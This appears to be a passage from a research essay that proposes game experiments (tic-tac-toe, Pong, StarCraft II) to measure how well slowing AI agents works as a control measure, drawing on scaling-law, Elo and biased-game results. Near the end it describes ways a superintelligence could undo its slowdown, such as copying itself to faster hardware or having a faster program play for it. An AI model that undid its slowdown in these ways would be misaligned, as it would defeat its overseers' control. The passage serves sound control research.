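If the network is too small, the first term on the right is large and more training barely helps. If the agent has trained too little, the second term is large and a bigger network barely helps. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each task. Once they left out the start of training, the formula matched the learning curves in all the tasks.

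It also implies that the best network size for a compute budget C grows as Cˣ, where x = 1/(1 + α_N/α_E). The last column below gives the factor by which the best network grows when the budget increases tenfold:

| Tasks | Exponent x | Growth of best network |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen games | 0.40–0.65 | 2.5–4.5 times |
| MNIST digits | 0.66–0.80 | 4.6–6.3 times |
| Dota 2, one against one | 0.76 | 5.8 times |

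The curve had the same form in the digit task and Dota 2, but its exponent depended mainly on which of the three domains a task belonged to. Procgen resembles Dota 2 much more than the digit task does, yet the digit task's exponent is closer to Dota 2's, so resemblance was a poor guide to the exponent. The constants for the digit task and Dota 2 were still far apart. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the simplest version of the digit task.

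These exponents may partly reflect how they were measured. Within each domain, Hilton and colleagues used mostly the same network design and training settings, so they could not separate the effect of the task from that of the set-up. They also took snapshots during each training run instead of tuning a separate run for every compute budget. Earlier researchers who did something similar with language models got an exponent of about 0.73, but a more careful study later found about 0.50. The true exponent might be near 0.5 in every domain, but we can't tell from their data.

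An easier version of the same game was a better, though not perfect, guide to the exponent. In two of the three Procgen games, the easy and hard modes had exponents within 0.03 of each other. In StarPilot, the exponent was 0.65 in easy mode and 0.54 in hard mode.

### What the horizon experiment could show

StarCraft II games are much longer than games of tic-tac-toe, so it would help to know how the length of a task affects these curves. Hilton and colleagues tested one aspect of length, the *horizon*, with the digits. The horizon, h, is roughly the number of steps over which the training algorithm credits rewards to an action. They varied it from 1 to 256 steps by setting the discount factor to γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). At h = 1, γ is zero, and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and each answer also gets credit for many later rewards that it did not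 affect. This adds noise, so the agent needs more training examples.

The number of steps an agent needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to a + b × h, where h is the horizon and a and b depend on the network. When b × h is much larger than a, doubling the horizon roughly doubles the amount of training needed. The exponent x also fell, from 0.80 at the shortest horizon to 0.66 at the longest, but the larger networks had not trained for long enough at long horizons, which probably lowered the estimate. A longer horizon mostly multiplied the amount of training needed without changing the form of the curve.

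The digits in this task are independent of each other, so naming one correctly has no effect on which comes next. In StarCraft II, the workers a player builds in the second minute gather the resources for its army in the tenth. An agent has to discover such plans, and its early choices change what it sees later. The experiment measured how much harder a task becomes when an agent has to consider a long stretch of time, but only where its actions have no later effects. It cannot show how much harder a task becomes when early decisions matter later.

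A commenter on *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* suggested cutting StarCraft II games into pieces of various lengths, training agents on them, and measuring how the amount of training needed grows with length.

The horizon matters for experiments on speed because a slower agent makes fewer decisions in the same time. Suppose the benefit of an order in StarCraft II comes five minutes later. An agent that decides every six seconds makes 50 decisions in that time, and one that decides every 30 seconds makes ten. If the formula for the digits applied, the slower agent might need as little as a fifth of the training steps to learn the connection between the order and its benefit. Slowness could therefore make long-term plans easier to learn while making fights harder to win. In Pong, where the benefit of returning the ball comes within seconds, an experimenter would mostly see the harm from slowness.

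Curves can also fit poorly near the top of the scale. For Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues measured strength with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, and the simplest fit became less accurate for the strongest agents. They tried two formulas that include a maximum rating, but one put it at 35 and the other at 54, and they had no good reason to prefer either. A curve from Pong won't show where skill stops rising in Dota 2, since they couldn't tell even from tens of billions of training steps in Dota 2 itself.

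Intrinsic performance would still be useful for comparing slowdowns across games. An experimenter could look up how much training a full-speed agent needs to match the slowed agent's score. If the slowed agent plays like a full-speed agent with a third of the training, the slowdown is equivalent to a threefold cut in training. That factor means the same thing in Pong and in StarCraft II, whereas recovering 120 lost Elo points may take little training in one game and a lot in another. But Hilton's formula has no term for speed, so nobody knows whether the factor follows a simple curve.

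### Why one Elo number can mislead

Elo assumes that players form a single ladder, and some games fit this assumption better than others. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes *transitive* strength, which moves a player up the ladder, from cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

One way to measure how much room a game has for cycles is to count the information that each player can send the other through its moves before the result is settled. A player that can send n bits can signal which of 2ⁿ strategies it is using. Each player could begin by signalling its strategy's number and reading its opponent's, then look up in a table which of the two strategies is supposed to win, and play to bring that about. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle through all the strategies.

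Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. Ten minutes of StarCraft II allows at least 36,000 bits, enough for a cycle of 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ strategies, if each player can make 60 small movements a second without affecting the result. Both figures are lower limits, and no sensible player would use these artificial strategies. StarCraft II has far more room for cycles, but this comparison doesn't measure how often good players run into them.

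Czarnecki and colleagues also looked for cycles among less artificial players. For small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and 3×3 Hex, they created about 1,000 players per game, mostly by varying how deeply a program searched. They found the mixture of players that no other player could beat on average, set its members aside as the top group, and repeated this with the rest. A large group means that many styles of similar strength counter one another. The groups were small among the strongest and weakest players and largest in the middle, which is the spinning-top shape that the paper's title refers to.

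A slowdown that cuts a strong player's search would move the player down from the narrow top towards the wide middle. For tic-tac-toe, the researchers calculated the length of cycle guaranteed to exist among players with a given search depth, and found that it dropped rapidly as the depth increased. Elo may therefore be least reliable for the players that a slowdown experiment has to rate.

Suppose a slowed agent has strong defences. It wins 90% of its games against opponents that attack early and 10% against opponents that build up an economy first, and the two kinds of opponent are evenly matched. In a test with equal numbers of both, the slowed agent scores 50% and looks exactly as strong as they are. With three early attackers for every economic player, it scores 70%, a lead of about 147 Elo points, although neither the agent nor its speed has changed. An overseer who wanted to know whether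 the slowdown was severe enough would need separate results for each kind of opponent, especially the kind that resembles the overseer.

Czarnecki and colleagues' data from StarCraft II show the same shape, but the data come from the 900 agents in AlphaStar's final league and may not represent the game as a whole. The league's training produced agents that could beat earlier ones, but the earliest agents never learned to defend against later ones. The researchers expect a more even sample of players to change the lower part of the shape.

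Cycles affect training too. When the researchers simulated learning with only a few past opponents, the learner kept cycling through the same strategies. With a large enough set of opponents, it reached the strongest strategy in almost every real game they tested. Simple self-play may be enough to train agents in a board game, but for StarCraft II, AlphaStar's developers added agents trained to find weaknesses in the others.

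A simple game can still have many cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, the three strategies beat each other in a cycle, so they can't be ranked by strength. In Blotto, where players divide their troops among several battlefields, the groups of strategies that beat each other in cycles keep growing as play gets stronger, because strong play requires more and more mixing of strategies. An action ratio changes the rules of tic-tac-toe, so the experimenter has to check the new game for cycles before relying on Elo.

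### How a small game can mislead about speed

A small game may have a low ceiling on skill. On a three-by-three tic-tac-toe board, a player who places two marks per turn wins on its second turn against any opponent, so the slowed player gains nothing from further training. An experimenter would conclude that no amount of skill makes up for moving half as often, which may be false on a larger board. If the slowdown cuts thinking time instead of turns, the ceiling makes the slowdown look useless as a means of control, because an agent that already plays perfectly with little search loses nothing by searching less.

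A small game may also lack a strategy that works for a slow player. In StarCraft II, a player who can give few orders can build photon cannons, which fire at nearby enemies by themselves, and put its remaining effort into its economy. Pong has no such option, because the paddle returns a ball only if the player moves it there. Simplifying a game can remove these options unintentionally. The original Space Invaders has bunkers that shield the player, but Young and Tian left them out of MinAtar because they were hard to reproduce on a small grid. Anokin's agents lost almost three quarters of their score in the MinAtar version with a delay of only two steps. It is unknown whether they would have lost less with bunkers, but a game without shelter can exaggerate the harm from slowness.

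Board games do offer some strategies that suit a slower player. In some training games for KataGo, a strong Go program, one side searches up to eight times as many positions as the other, and both sides are given this information. The side with less search learns to prefer simple positions, where shallow search does less harm. A small game therefore needs enough variety for a slowed player to steer towards positions where its slowness matters less.

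Many small games have only one time scale. In Pong, the agent has to make every decision before the ball arrives, so its performance may drop sharply once it is too slow to do so. StarCraft II players control individual soldiers within fractions of a second, respond to attacks within tens of seconds and expand their economy over several minutes. Slowing an agent tenfold might ruin its control of soldiers but hardly affect its expansion. In *JEV-Star*, a model that took 27.6 seconds per reply still served as the planner. A complex game could therefore have several smaller drops in performance at different speeds, instead of one large drop as in Pong.

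Whether a result carries over also depends on how much a single step changes the game. Young and Tian assumed that one action has a larger effect on a coarse grid, so they made their games randomly repeat the agent's previous action 10% of the time, rather than the 25% often used for full-size Atari games. If they are right, a delay of one step is also a larger handicap in the small game than in the full-size one. Experimenters comparing the two should measure delay against events in the game, such as the time the ball takes to cross the screen.

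Finally, a player in tic-tac-toe or Pong can't act outside the rules to give itself more time, copy itself to a faster computer or get a faster program to play in its place. Leong's main worry about ordinary slow computers was that a superintelligence would do such things, and Pan's experiments showed that a slow model can prepare a faster one when researchers arrange it. A small game measures the effect of a slowdown the player can't undo, so it probably makes slowing look safer than it would be. StarCraft II has the same limitation when the agent can only send commands to the game. Testing whether a system can undo its own slowdown requires a different kind of experiment.

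### The case for complex games

Leong preferred StarCraft II because it gives agents room for unexpected behaviour and because human evaluators can follow it. The first three problems above strengthen his first reason, because each comes from something the small game leaves out, and an experimenter can only add back what they have thought of. A complex game may let agents cope with slowness in a way that nobody predicted.

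Complex commercial games have another advantage, which Young and Tian mention when discussing Atari. An independent company designed them, so researchers have less opportunity to choose problems that suit their own methods. Someone who writes a version of Pong for a slowdown experiment chooses the ball's speed and the paddle's length. These choices largely determine the speed at which the slow player starts to miss, so the experimenter could unintentionally decide the result in advance.

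The researchers who argue for small environments also want to keep large ones. Young and Tian offer MinAtar as an efficient way to check an idea, and write that it is not a challenge on the level of Go or StarCraft. Obando-Ceron and Castro ask only that reviewers stop dismissing work on small problems.

However, results from a complex game can be as misleading as those from a simple one. Leong's experiment had a probable software bug, an agent with no practice at slow speeds and only ten games per setting. These faults can be avoided, but this is harder in a complex game because it has more code that could contain bugs, training takes more computation and each game takes longer. According to Young and Tian, researchers rarely repeat an Atari experiment more than five times because of the computation required, whereas Young and Tian trained 30 agents for each combination of method and game.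 When a slowed agent loses in StarCraft II, it is also hard to tell whether it defended too late, scouted too little or carried out old orders.

Young and Tian think that researchers too often jump from very simple problems to complex ones, and that games of intermediate complexity should fill the gap. MiniRTS suits slowdown experiments because it has an economy but training agents on it takes little compute. An experimenter could measure the curve in a board game, predict how it should change when the slowed player can invest in an economy, and test that prediction in MiniRTS with hundreds of games per setting. The experimenter would then need to run only a few matches in StarCraft II, at the speed ratios where the prediction is most likely to fail.

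## How would the experiment be set up in tic-tac-toe and in Pong?

Nobody appears to have published results for either game from the experiment that the commenter on Leong's post proposed. The design below draws on the rules of the two games, mathematical results about games with unequal numbers of moves, and the method Jones used to rate his Hex agents.

### Slowing a player who takes turns

Tic-tac-toe belongs to a family called *m,n,k-games*. Two players take turns marking empty squares on an m-by-n board, and the first to get k marks in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line wins. Tic-tac-toe is the 3,3,3-game, and one common version of Gomoku is the 15,15,5-game.

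An experimenter can slow one of the players in three ways:

- **Fewer marks per turn.** The faster player places two marks on each turn, and the slower player places one.
- **A smaller search budget.** Both players place one mark per turn, but the slower one examines fewer positions before choosing.
- **Skipped turns.** Both players place one mark per turn, but the slower one misses some of its turns, such as every third.

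A smaller search budget reduces the computation behind each decision but not the number of decisions, and Jones's exchange rate between search and training already gives a rough estimate of how much this weakens play. Giving one player fewer marks per turn or fewer turns sets the ratio of actions between the players. Missing every second turn has the same effect as facing an opponent who places two marks at a time, but skipped turns also allow ratios such as 2:3 or 9:10.

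On a 3×3 board, the faster player's quick win at 1:2 doesn't depend on moving first, so this board is useless for that ratio. By the faster player's second turn, the slower one has only two marks and can't have won. The faster player just needs a line that contains one of its own marks and none of its opponent's. There are three possible openings:

- **The slower player starts in the centre.** The faster player takes a corner, where two sides of the board meet. The slower player can block only one of those sides, and the faster player fills the other.
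- **It starts in a corner.** The faster player takes the centre, where four lines cross. The opening mark blocks one line and the slower player's next mark blocks another, which leaves two.
- **It starts in the middle of a side.** The faster player takes the centre again, and two lines are left for the same reason.

In all three cases, the faster player doesn't even need the second mark of its first turn.

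A larger board doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the players need five in a row on a 15×15 board. The slower player starts, the faster player puts one mark in open space, and the slower player replies. Four lines run through the faster player's mark, and the slower player's two marks can lie on at most two of them. The faster player picks a line with neither of those marks on it and adds a mark on each side of its first, which makes three in a row with at least two empty squares at each end. The slower player can block only one end, so the faster player puts two marks at the other end and wins on its third turn.

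The experimenter therefore has to require a longer line to win or use a speed ratio closer to 1. The program can produce any ratio with a counter. Each time the faster player places a mark, the program adds the ratio, say 2/3, to the slower player's counter. When the counter reaches 1, the slower player places a mark and the program subtracts 1. At 2/3 the slower player misses every third turn, and at 0.9 it misses every tenth.

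### What mathematicians know about unequal moves

Mathematicians have studied such games for decades, and *Positional Games* (Krivelevich, 2014) surveys their work. In a *positional game*, two players take turns claiming parts of a board, and certain sets of parts are winning sets. If one player claims p parts per turn and the other claims q, the pair p:q is the game's *bias*. Václav Chvátal and Paul Erdős introduced biased games in 1978.

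Most of the results concern *Maker-Breaker* games, in which Maker tries to complete a winning set and Breaker only tries to prevent it. Breaker can't win with a line of its own, so Maker never has to defend, which can change the result. *Towards solving the 7-in-a-row game* (2021) notes that 3×3 tic-tac-toe is a draw under the ordinary rules but a win for Maker under Maker-Breaker rules.

One of these results explains why a larger board can favour the faster player. Divide the board into separate groups of k squares in a row. Maker places two marks per turn and spreads them evenly over the groups that Breaker hasn't touched, while Breaker spoils one group per turn. As the number of untouched groups shrinks, Maker's marks go further. Chvátal and Erdős proved that with n groups, Maker fills one of them if

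k ≤ 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)

The sum grows slowly but without limit. It passes 5 with 84 groups, which fit on a 21×21 board, and 10 with 12,368 groups, which need a board of about 354×354. For any k, then, there is a board on which a slower player that only blocks must lose. (Under the ordinary rules, it could gain time by threatening a line of its own.)

József Beck found a condition that guarantees a win for Breaker. When Maker places two marks and Breaker one, the condition is

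N × 2^(−k/2) < 1/2

where N is the number of possible lines of length k. A 19×19 board has 132 lines of 17 squares, and 132 × 2^(−8.5) is about 0.36, so the slower player can always prevent 17 in a row. The condition fails for 16. At 1:2, five in a row is therefore far too easy for the faster player and 17 is impossible against perfect defence. Test games would have to find the lengths in between at which skill decides the result.

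The right line length depends only weakly on how long the game lasts. Pluhár (2004), in *The Recycled Kaplansky's Game*, studied an easier version in which Maker's marks don't have to be next to each other, as long as Breaker has none on the same line. He showed that if Maker places two marks per turn to Breaker's one, Maker can force a line of roughly log2(n) marks in a game of n turns, but no more than 2 × log2(n) + 8. Doubling the number of turns raises the lower bound by about one mark and the upper bound by two.

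The game depends on how many marks each player places per turn, as well as on the ratio between them. If both players place two marks per turn on a 3×3 board, their speeds are equal, as in ordinary tic-tac-toe, but the first player can always win. It takes the centre and any other square, its opponent can block only two of the four lines through the centre, and it completes one of the others on its next turn. *Doubly biased Maker-Breaker Connectivity game* (2011) also notes that moving twice per turn instead of once can change a game considerably. *Asymptotically Optimal Threshold Bias for the (a : b) Maker-Breaker Minimum Degree* (2024) accordingly fixes a, the number of moves Maker gets per turn, before defining the value of b, Breaker's number, at which Breaker starts to win. An experimenter should therefore report both numbers, or use the counter, which always gives out marks one at a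 time.

In Connect6, the first player opens with one stone, after which the players alternate placing two stones per turn, and six in a row wins. The players move at the same speed, but whoever has just moved is one stone ahead. Wu and Huang, who introduced the game in *A new family of k-in-a-row games*, argue that fairness requires the opening turn to be half as long as the others. Hsieh and Tsai (2007), in *On the fairness and complexity of generalized k-in-a-row games*, proved that with two stones per turn, neither player can force a line of 15 or more. Connect6 is a useful model for the equal-speed baseline because its designers worked to remove the advantage of moving first.

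Placing more than one mark per turn also increases the number of possible moves. On an empty 15×15 board, an agent has 225 choices for a single mark but 25,200 for a pair. An agent that chose both marks at once would have a much harder learning problem than its slower opponent, so it should choose them one after the other.

Hex has no draws, but a ratio of 1:2 is too severe there as well. *Infinite Hex is a draw* (2022) proves that on an endless board, a player with two stones per turn can force a win against a player with one. The faster player chooses a path. When its opponent plays next to the path, it usually places two stones directly across from that move, which keeps the path closed. According to the paper, a similar strategy wins on some finite boards. Even a weak agent might learn such a simple rule, so the result at 1:2 would be a poor measure of skill.

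The proof does not hold if the slower player decides when its opponent gets the second stone, and nobody knows who wins in that case. The experimenter should therefore fix the schedule of extra moves in advance and show it to both agents.

These theorems describe perfect players, so they can't show how much skill makes up for a slowdown, but they do provide a check on the results. Maker-Breaker games are *bias monotone*, meaning that an extra mark per turn never hurts Breaker. If an agent does worse as Breaker when it gets more marks per turn, the cause must be its training or its search.

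A result about the *connectivity game* gives a reason to concentrate on matches between agents of unequal strength. In this game, players claim links between n points, and Maker tries to connect all the points. Maker claims one link per turn. If both players play perfectly, Breaker starts to win when it can claim about n/ln(n) links per turn, or roughly 145 for 1,000 points. Krivelevich explains that this threshold is about the same if both players choose at random, so raising both players' skill together from random to perfect play hardly changes it. This isn't true of every game.

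### A delayed paddle in Pong

Suppose a ball takes 2 seconds to cross the court. The paddle is a fifth of the court's height and moves one court-height per second. When the opponent hits the ball, the agent works out where it will arrive and sends the paddle there, but the command takes effect only after a delay.

A paddle at one edge has to move at most 0.8 court-heights, because it already covers the nearest fifth. That takes 0.8 seconds, so a delay of up to 1.2 seconds costs nothing. A paddle in the centre has to move at most 0.4 court-heights, so it can tolerate a delay of 1.6 seconds. If the ball is equally likely to arrive anywhere, the paddle returns these shares:

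| Delay | Paddle starts at an edge | Paddle starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 100% | 100% |
| 1.4 s | 80% | 100% |
| 1.6 s | 60% | 100% |
| 1.8 s | 40% | 60% |
| 2.0 s | 20% | 20% |

Both columns have a threshold beyond which the score falls in a straight line. An agent can learn to move its threshold by returning to the centre after each hit. Even with a delay of 1.6 seconds, it has just enough time to do this, because the paddle needs at most another 0.4 seconds to reach the centre and arrives as the opponent hits the ball.

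An agent that trained without a delay has no reason to learn to return to the centre, since it can reach every ball from the edge. With a delay of 1.4 seconds, it could miss a fifth of the balls when it starts at the edge, while an agent that trained with the delay would miss none. This difference is an off-policy handicap. When the delay is longer than 1.6 seconds, returning to the centre is no longer enough, and the agent has to predict the opponent's shot before the opponent makes it.

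The threshold also depends on the type of command. Many versions of Pong accept only "up", "down" or "stay" instead of a target position, and the paddle follows the latest command until it gets another. The agent then has to send a second command at the right moment to stop the paddle in the right place.

If the agent can send a command every 0.4 seconds, and the last interval ends as the ball arrives, the paddle moves in steps of 0.4 court-heights. Starting from the centre, it can reach only the centre and the two edges, so it returns 60% of balls. With commands every 0.2 seconds, it can return them all. If the agent could name a target position, it would return every ball even at 1.6 seconds per command. The type of command therefore greatly affects how slow the agent can be and still play well.

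Held directions can also make a slower agent look better. At 0.5 seconds per command, the agent can run the paddle into a wall, where it stops, and then bring it back half a court. This lets it reach positions just above and below the centre, so it can return 80% of balls, more than at 0.4 seconds. The improvement is a coincidence of these particular settings, and varying the ball's speed from one rally to the next would average out such effects.

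Two good players can rally forever if the slower one's delay is below the threshold. Above it, the slower player loses nearly every point, so few delays produce an intermediate win rate. The experimenter can produce more of them by speeding up the ball during each rally. If each hit shortens the crossing time by 5%, a centred paddle with a delay of 0.2 seconds can no longer reach every ball after 24 hits. With a delay of 0.8 seconds this happens after 10 hits, and with 1.4 seconds after 3. A skilled opponent can exploit this by aiming at the edges, while a weak one may miss before the rally gets that long.

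### Training and rating the agents

The procedure follows Jones's, with speed as an additional variable:

1. **Choose the rules.** At equal speed, Hsieh and Tsai report that the second player can always prevent eight in a row, and that nobody had settled six or seven on an endless board. Six or seven on a 15×15 board is therefore a sensible starting point. Maker-Breaker rules avoid draws. In Pong, the paddles keep the same speed and length, and only the interval between commands or the delay changes.
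2. **Train one family of agents at all ratios.** Each training game uses a randomly chosen ratio. The network receives both players' speeds as input, along with the counter in tic-tac-toe or the time until the next command in Pong. In self-play, a copy of the agent plays at the other speed, so the agent practises on both sides.
3. **Vary network size and training compute.** Jones used networks from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024. He saved snapshots at evenly spaced points on a logarithmic scale of compute, up to 21 per run.
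4. **Play every pair on both sides.** In Maker-Breaker tic-tac-toe, each pair needs four kinds of match, because either agent can be the slower one and either can be Maker. The experimenter should record these separately. If an agent wins 95% of its games as Maker and 5% as Breaker, the average of 50% would wrongly suggest an even contest.
5. **Fit the results.** The simplest formula is

D = β × log10(C₁/C₂) + σ × log10(r)

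In this formula, D is the slower player's Elo lead, C₁ is its training compute, C₂ is the faster player's training compute, and r is the slower player's speed divided by the faster player's. At half speed, r is 0.5 and its logarithm is negative, so the second term lowers the slower player's lead. β is the number of Elo points the slower player gains from ten times as much training, and σ is the number it loses from running at a tenth of the speed.

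The players are even when D is zero, which gives

C₁/C₂ = r^(−σ/β)

This is how much more training the slower player needs. The table gives forecasts for σ = 400, or 120 points per halving of speed, as in the simplest form of Leong's product. The slopes β come from earlier board-game studies.

| β | Training needed at half speed | Training needed at a tenth of the speed | Slowdown that cancels ten times the training |
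|---|---|---|---|
| 220 (Connect Four) | 3.5 times | 66 times | 3.5 times |
| 500 (Hex) | 1.7 times | 6.3 times | 18 times |

Neither slope comes from games with unequal speeds, so these figures mainly show how important it is to measure β and σ in the same game.

The experimenter could test whether the formula is too simple by adding two terms. The first, λ × (log10(r))², allows the line to bend. The second, κ × log10(C₁/C₀) × log10(r), where C₀ is any fixed amount of compute, allows the loss from a given slowdown to differ between stronger and weaker agents. The experimenter should fit the flat parts of the curve separately, as Jones did.

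Elo ratings from different ratios are not directly comparable, because adding 100 points to every player's rating at one ratio wouldn't change any predicted result. The safest measurement is therefore the amount of training at which a slowed agent and a full-speed agent win equally often, since it doesn't require a common Elo scale.

### Controls

Each game should be played under two conditions to separate the effect of acting rarely from the effect of acting late. In tic-tac-toe, the slower player should play one version in which it chooses from the current board and another in which it chooses from the board as it was one turn earlier, losing its mark if the chosen square is now occupied. In Pong, the agent should play once with rare commands based on the current state and once with frequent commands based on an old state.

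When no command arrives, the paddle could by default stop, keep moving or return to the centre. Returning to the centre would give the slowed agent the strategy it was supposed to learn, so the experimenter should test at least two defaults.

A player that places two marks per turn and searches before each one also does twice as much searching per turn as a player that places one. This is realistic if the faster player runs on faster hardware, but it mixes the effect of placing more marks with the effect of searching more. Running the same ratio of marks with equal search per turn would separate the two effects.

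Jones had perfect play as a fixed standard for Hex, but in m,n,k-games the time needed to compute it grows quickly with the size of the board. Hsu, Ko and colleagues solved the 7,7,5-game in about a minute, but the 8,8,5-game took about three days. Those solutions apply only when both players have equal speeds, so each other speed ratio needs a separate solution. A 4×4 board has at most 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, arrangements of marks, so an ordinary computer can solve the game at every ratio and provide a perfect player as the fixed opponent.

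On larger boards, the opponent can be a scripted blocker based on Beck's proof. When Maker places two marks per turn, the script gives each unblocked line a weight that grows by a factor of √2 with every mark Maker adds. It then blocks the square whose lines have the largest total weight. The script is fast, never changes, and is unbeatable whenever Beck's condition holds. In Pong, the opponent can be a script that calculates where the ball will land.

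An agent that trains at every ratio may be worse at each one than a specialist that trains only at that ratio. The experimenter should train a few specialists with the same total compute and compare them with the general agent. If the specialist at 1:2 easily beats the general agent at 1:2, the general agent's loss at that ratio is partly due to too little practice.

### What would count against each side

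A bend in the line would count against Leong's product, and so would a slope that changes with strength. If stronger agents lost fewer points each time their speed was halved, overseers would have to slow each new system by more than the product implies. Pong will probably show a bend because of its threshold, so a straight line in tic-tac-toe alone would be weak support for the product.

The chimpanzee argument would lose support if the same modest slowdown cancelled each tenfold increase in training, even between the weakest and strongest agents.

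Slowing some agents that trained only at 1:1 would test the commenter's claim about the off-policy handicap. If these agents lose no more than those that practised at every ratio, the commenter was wrong about these games.

Leong expected reasoning models to adapt without practice. To test this, the experimenter could give one the rules and the action ratio, and compare it with a trained agent that is equally strong at 1:1. The experimenter would then slow both by the same factor against the same opponents. If the model falls behind the agent as they slow, that would be evidence against Leong's prediction.

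The two games might also give different results. If running at half speed hurt performance as much as a twofold cut in training in tic-tac-toe, but as much as a hundredfold cut in Pong, the choice of game would matter more than the slowdown. That would count against the commenter's hope that one very simple game is enough. Similar factors in both games would weaken Leong's case for using StarCraft II, especially if MiniRTS also gave a similar factor.
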